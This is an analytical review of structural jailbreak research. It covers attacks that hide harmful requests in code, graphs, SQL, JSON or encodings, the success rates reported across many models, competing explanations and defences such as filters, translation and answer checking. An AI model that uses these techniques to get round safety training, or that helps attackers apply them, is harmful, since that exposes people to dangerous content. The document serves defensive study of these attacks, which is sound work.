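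The closest evidence comes from other jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues re-tested their 11 jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with newer models, especially within the same family. Some attacks also did much worse than their original papers had reported. These attacks often rewrote or split up the request, and the model answered a different question. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they couldn't follow the instructions, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64.

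Fang and colleagues used a single judge to score all 30 attacks and found a similar decline. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. Rates for individual attacks on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%. Attacks that put the request into a formal structure, such as code or a specification, averaged 65.2% on that model, compared with 26.0% for attacks that disguised the request. But only three of the 30 attacks used a formal structure, and they averaged 2.1% on another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B.

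## Whether rare structure explains the results, and which defences follow

Li and colleagues explain the success of their attack with an argument that has three premises:

1. Trees, graphs and similar structures are rare in the text that language models learn from.
2. Because the structures are rare, safety training does not teach a model to refuse harmful requests that appear inside them.
3. Filling in a structure is a task in its own right, and the instruction to finish it competes with the training to refuse.

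Premises 1 and 2 amount to mismatched generalization, and premise 3 to competing objectives. The two explanations point to different defences. If models comply because their training never included a refusal inside a graph, developers can add such refusals to the training data. That would help much less if models comply because they have learned to finish whatever they are given half done.

### Whether the structures are rare

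Li and colleagues did not measure how often their structures occur in training data. They cite a 2022 overview that lists sources such as Wikipedia, books and web pages, and infer that most of the text is ordinary prose. That is surely true, but training data is so large that even a small share of it can be a lot of text. Python classes, which had the highest average success rate of the twelve structures, come from one of the most widely used programming languages.

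Rarity can also make the attack fail, because a model that can't parse a graph can't fill it with harmful content. Mismatched generalization requires a format that the model learned in pretraining but that safety training didn't cover.

In *Making Them a Malicious Database*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) presented QueryAttack, which rewrites a request as a database query or a piece of code. They chose nine notations, including Python and C++, because models had been trained on many examples of them. On the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the most effective notation got harmful answers to 82% of the AdvBench requests.

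Li and colleagues explained their weakest group, tables, differently. They suggested that tables are common among structures of this kind, so developers had probably covered them in safety training. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because any structure's success or failure can be attributed to whether safety training covered it. And if the explanation were right, Python classes should have done poorly too, since they are at least as common as LaTeX tables.

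### Tests with common, rare and invented formats

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing rarity directly. Its attack hides a request in a program that the model has to complete. The researchers wrote the program in Python, C++ and Go, and tried each version on 50 requests. Public collections of code contain much less Go than Python or C++, so if rarity makes the attack more effective, the Go version should work best.

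| Model | Python | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude 1 | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 12% | 16% | 40% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that safety training carries over less well to less popular programming languages. The GPT-4 results fit that conclusion, but on Claude 2 almost the whole increase in compliance came with the move from Python to C++, which the researchers count as popular. With the further move to Go, Claude 2 complied with only one more request. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 complied so often in Python that their compliance had little room to rise.

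In *StructTransform*, Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of formats, including two that language models invented for the study. They took 159 harmful requests, had another model rewrite each one in the chosen format, and allowed up to ten tries. The table shows their results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that complied with 0.6% of the same requests when they were written in plain words.

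| Format | Requests that succeeded | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| SQL (database queries) | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Cypher (queries for graph databases) | 82.4% | 20.0% |
| Protocol Buffers (data exchange) | 27.7% | 57.2% |
| Symlogix (invented by GPT-4o) | 23.3% | 72.0% |
| JSON | 17.0% | 81.0% |
| XML | 14.5% | 80.8% |
| YAML (often used for settings files) | 12.6% | 56.7% |
| Sylph (invented by Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 9.4% | 83.8% |

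These results are hard to reconcile with rarity as the main cause. Nothing is rarer than a syntax that didn't exist before the experiment, yet the two invented ones did far worse than SQL, which programmers use everywhere. Claude refused most of the prompts written in them, so it wasn't simply failing to read them. (Each of these prompts had to include a long definition of the new syntax, which may have looked suspicious in itself.)

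The two formats at the top of the table are query languages, which request records from a database, while the other established formats describe how data is laid out. Models may have a stronger tendency to answer queries, or safety training may have covered data formats but not query languages. Either would explain the gap without rarity. The pattern isn't universal, though. Zou and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B refused SQL-style requests more often than requests written as most other kinds of code, possibly because SQL reads a little like English.

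JSON did much better on other models, succeeding with 62% of requests on GPT-4o and with 79% and 84% on two Llama models. Yoosuf and colleagues think Claude resisted JSON because existing collections of jailbreaks already include it, which is the same kind of explanation Li and colleagues gave for tables. Yoosuf and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly teaches models to react to patterns of tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than to harmful ideas. They infer this from the success rates and did not examine what happens inside the models.

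### What structure adds on GPT-4o

In one experiment, Li and colleagues tested each component of their attack by itself on GPT-4o. A graph alone succeeded on 37.69% of requests, and none of the others exceeded 7.5%.

So structure contributed something on this model that the other methods did not. The parts also reinforced each other. If a graph and the strongest of the other methods had worked independently, using both would have succeeded with about 42% of requests:

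1 − (1 − 0.3769) × (1 − 0.075) ≈ 0.42

The best combined attack reached 94.62%.

But this test used only one structure on one model, and both were favourable choices. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo was more vulnerable to structure than GPT-4o, and graphs were the structure that worked best on GPT-4o. The same test with XML, which never succeeded on GPT-4o, would have made structure look useless.

The experiment also lacked a version of the completion task in plain prose, with the same content written as ordinary sentences containing gaps. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 37.69% is due to the graph and how much to the task of filling it in.

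### Unfamiliar structure, disguised words or a task to finish

The attack may therefore work because the layout is unfamiliar, because the wording is disguised, or because the model is responding to an unfinished task.

Disguise can't explain the structure-only results, because the harmful words in those prompts were visible. It probably explains much of the later increase, since Claude 3 Opus resisted structure almost completely until an encoding hid the words.

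However, the effects of disguise and structure are easy to confuse. Ren and colleagues varied how their program stored the request, and average success rose from 51% to 78% as the arrangement became less like prose. They attributed the rise to distance from natural language. But the less prose-like arrangements also made the wording harder to recognise, because they split the request into separate words, and the most successful one put those words out of order.

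The same study has good evidence that the task matters. It compared two prompts that were both written as programs. One included a comment asking the model for an answer, and the other had an unfinished list for the model to fill in. Filling in the list raised the success rate from 42% to 92% on Claude 1, from 10% to 24% on Claude 2, from 6% to 12% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 90% on GPT-3.5.

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues added a harmless textbook sorting algorithm to their code prompts. Success rose from 36% to 54% on Claude 2 and from 32% to 42% on GPT-4, whereas adding the algorithm to a plain-text request had no effect. The algorithm made the prompt more like ordinary code, so if rarity were the cause, success should have fallen. The researchers suggest that training on code biases models towards completing it, and that this bias can outweigh caution. This would be a case of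 competing objectives, and it would also explain why Python classes did so well in the StructuralSleight tests. The samples were small (the increase on GPT-4 amounts to five requests), but success rose on both models.

This evidence best supports the completion task as the explanation for the effect of structure alone, and disguise as the explanation for most of the later increase. Gaps in safety training probably contribute to both, but a structure's rarity in the training data is a poor guide to where those gaps are.

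### Why structure and encoding combine

Encoding and structural attacks cover each other's weaknesses, because encoding hides the words that a structural attack leaves visible, and the structure changes what the model has to do, which encoding alone does not.

In an experiment by Yoosuf and colleagues on Llama 3.2 90B, encoding alone got harmful answers to only 5.4% of requests, but the model explicitly refused just 8.6% of the prompts. Mostly it decoded the text without answering the request. JSON alone succeeded with 78.6% of requests, and JSON with the encoding reached 91%. The structure seems to have led the model to go on and answer the request after decoding it. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding an encoding and a role-play to JSON raised success from 17.0% to 93.7%.

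More layers don't always make an attack more successful, as the fully combined attack in StructuralSleight had already shown. The same additions lowered SQL's success rate on GPT-4o from 96.2% to 90.6%. On Llama 3.2 90B, they lowered the success rate of one invented syntax from 71% to 38%, largely because the model could no longer follow the prompt.

Addagada (2026), in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, tested a different second change, the language of the answer. The attack presents the request as the missing last entry in a small set of JSON data. On two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, it succeeded with 80% to 100% of requests in English, compared with 6.7% or less for direct requests. Requiring the answer in Spanish, Hindi or Arabic lowered the success rate in 11 of 12 conditions, in one case from 100% to 33%. One might expect the opposite, because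 safety training is mostly in English.

Addagada's two reasons are that the models wrote vaguer answers in the other languages and that, on one set of requests, the stronger model often ignored the language instruction and deflected the request in English. The finding doesn't contradict the StructuralSleight results, because each condition had only 30 requests and changing the answer language is not an encoding. It does show that the effects of two weaknesses don't necessarily add up when an attack combines them.

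Shida and colleagues found the opposite on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where one element had a success rate of 14.3% and a pair reached 71.4%. Adding a third element to the pair did not change the rate. The two rates represent one and five of seven categories of harm, so they are very coarse. A reasonable guess is that an extra layer helps when it removes whatever was still causing refusals, and otherwise gives the model more to get wrong.

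### What the models saw as "GB18030"

The encoding behind the headline result is also puzzling. Li and colleagues call it GB18030 encoding, and it produced their best combined results on GPT-4o, Claude 2.0 and Llama 3 70B. GB18030 is a Chinese government standard for storing text on computers, designed to cover Chinese characters and the world's other scripts.

Saving an English sentence in GB18030 normally changes neither its bytes nor how it looks on screen. According to the registration published by IANA (2002), the body that keeps the internet's register of character sets, the standard's single-byte codes are the same as those of ASCII, the basic code for English letters.

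Li and colleagues give an example of each of their other four encodings but not of this one, so it is unclear what the models received. The researchers may have written out the numerical value of each byte, which would have disguised the words. But ASCII would have given the same values, so the Chinese standard would have added nothing to the disguise.

Alternatively, the English may have reached the models unchanged. The much higher success rate on GPT-4o would then need another cause, such as the two harmless worked examples that came with each encoded request. Unchanged English seems less likely, since Claude 2.0 had resisted most requests with visible harmful words but complied with nearly all of these. But readers can't identify the disguise behind the paper's most quoted number, so that number is weak evidence about how much disguise matters.

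### Training on more formats

If the problem is a gap in safety training, the obvious remedy is to train models to refuse harmful requests written as trees, tables, code and query languages. Li and colleagues recommend including complex structures in safety training. This should help with the formats it covers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's resistance to JSON may be an example.

The same model's results with SQL show the limits of that approach. If Claude had learned to refuse harmful requests in JSON, it didn't extend those refusals to SQL, or to JSON with other disguises added. Attackers can pair any structure with any disguise, and language models can generate new syntaxes on request, so developers can't cover every combination individually.

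Some defences try to avoid this by targeting harmful content itself. Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt the internal activity associated with harmful answers. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activity during training so that it learns to behave safely under unfamiliar conditions. Yoosuf and colleagues tried eight structural attacks on small Llama models with each defence. After they replaced an encoding that was too hard for models of that size, at least one of the eight attacks worked for 90% or more of the requests. Latent adversarial training did hold up noticeably better against the attacks that combined structure with the easier encoding.

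Some models are much more resistant, however. According to Addagada, the study that introduced the missing-entry attack reported success rates of at most 24% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0% on six of the ten OpenAI models it tested. The two studies used different judges and requests, but the gap between those rates and the 80% to 100% on the Gemini models is large enough to suggest that some developers have defended against this kind of attack much better than others.

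### Filters for unusual text

A developer can also screen messages before they reach the model. One common idea is to measure perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter can block anything above a chosen threshold.

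This would be a natural defence if the structures were as rare as Li and colleagues assume. They discuss it in the 2025 version of their paper and note a trade-off, but give no measurements. A threshold low enough to catch every odd format would also block people pasting log files, chemical formulas or text in a rare language. And code is often very predictable, so a harmful request in a tidy Python class might pass easily.

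When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low rate of false alarms can block many more harmless messages than attacks. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages. It would block about 111 harmless messages for every attack it stopped.

Other filters alter the message instead of scoring it. Some rephrase the prompt, and others change random characters and check whether the model's answer changes. These filters work well against jailbreaks that depend on an exact string of odd characters, but a structured request still makes sense after a few small changes. In tests by Ren and colleagues, rephrasing lowered CodeAttack's success rate by at most 12 percentage points. Random changes lowered it by up to 52 points on GPT-4 but by no more than 4 on the other models. Zou and colleagues found that rephrasing lowered QueryAttack's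 success rate by 20 points on GPT-4 and raised it slightly on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Translating the request first

Zou and colleagues had more success with a defence designed for their own attack. It tells the model to work out the intent of a query, restate it in ordinary language, and then respond to the restated version. If a model can understand a disguised request well enough to answer it, it should also be able to restate it in the kind of language its existing safety training covers.

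They tested the defence on 50 requests:

| Model | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 36% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 92% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 76% |

(The paper gives the reduction on Gemini as 74 points, but its own figures make it 64.)

These are large improvements on three of the four models, although about a third of the requests still got through. The models evidently could refuse many of these requests once they were in plain words, so the query format had been keeping their safety training from applying. But translation turns the query into an ordinary question, which removes both the unfamiliar format and the unusual task, so the improvement doesn't show how much each contributed. The main results don't show how the defence affects harmless database queries, which a programmer would want the model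 to handle as written.

### Safeguards that can keep up with the model

Translation hardly helped GPT-3.5, which suggests that this kind of defence needs a capable model. In 2023, Wei and colleagues argued more generally for safety-capability parity, the principle that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. If a model can read Base64, for example, its filter should be able to read it too.

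Reasoning models offer one way to apply the principle, because the same system that decodes a request can also consider whether to answer it. Yoosuf and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason about safety rules. Their first attack succeeded with 46.5% of requests, and three more attacks on the remaining requests raised the total to 77.9%. Attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B eventually succeeded with every request, though those models faced eight attacks each and o1 only four. QueryAttack succeeded with 50% of a smaller set of requests on o1. Reasoning appears to help, but it was far from sufficient in these tests.

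### Checking the answer

The last place to intervene is after the model has written its answer. A checker at this stage doesn't need to recognise the trick in the prompt, so in principle it works whichever explanation of the attack is right, and also works against new attacks.

How well checking a model's answers works depends on the checker. Ren and colleagues ran CodeAttack's answers through OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful text but was not designed for code attacks. The tool reduced the success rate by 8 points on one model and by 2 or less on the other four. A capable checker with suitable instructions might do much better, since StructuralSleight's own judge became more accurate once its prompt was adapted to structured answers. The checker would still need to read the answer, which a jailbreak can prevent by asking for the reply in code or cipher.
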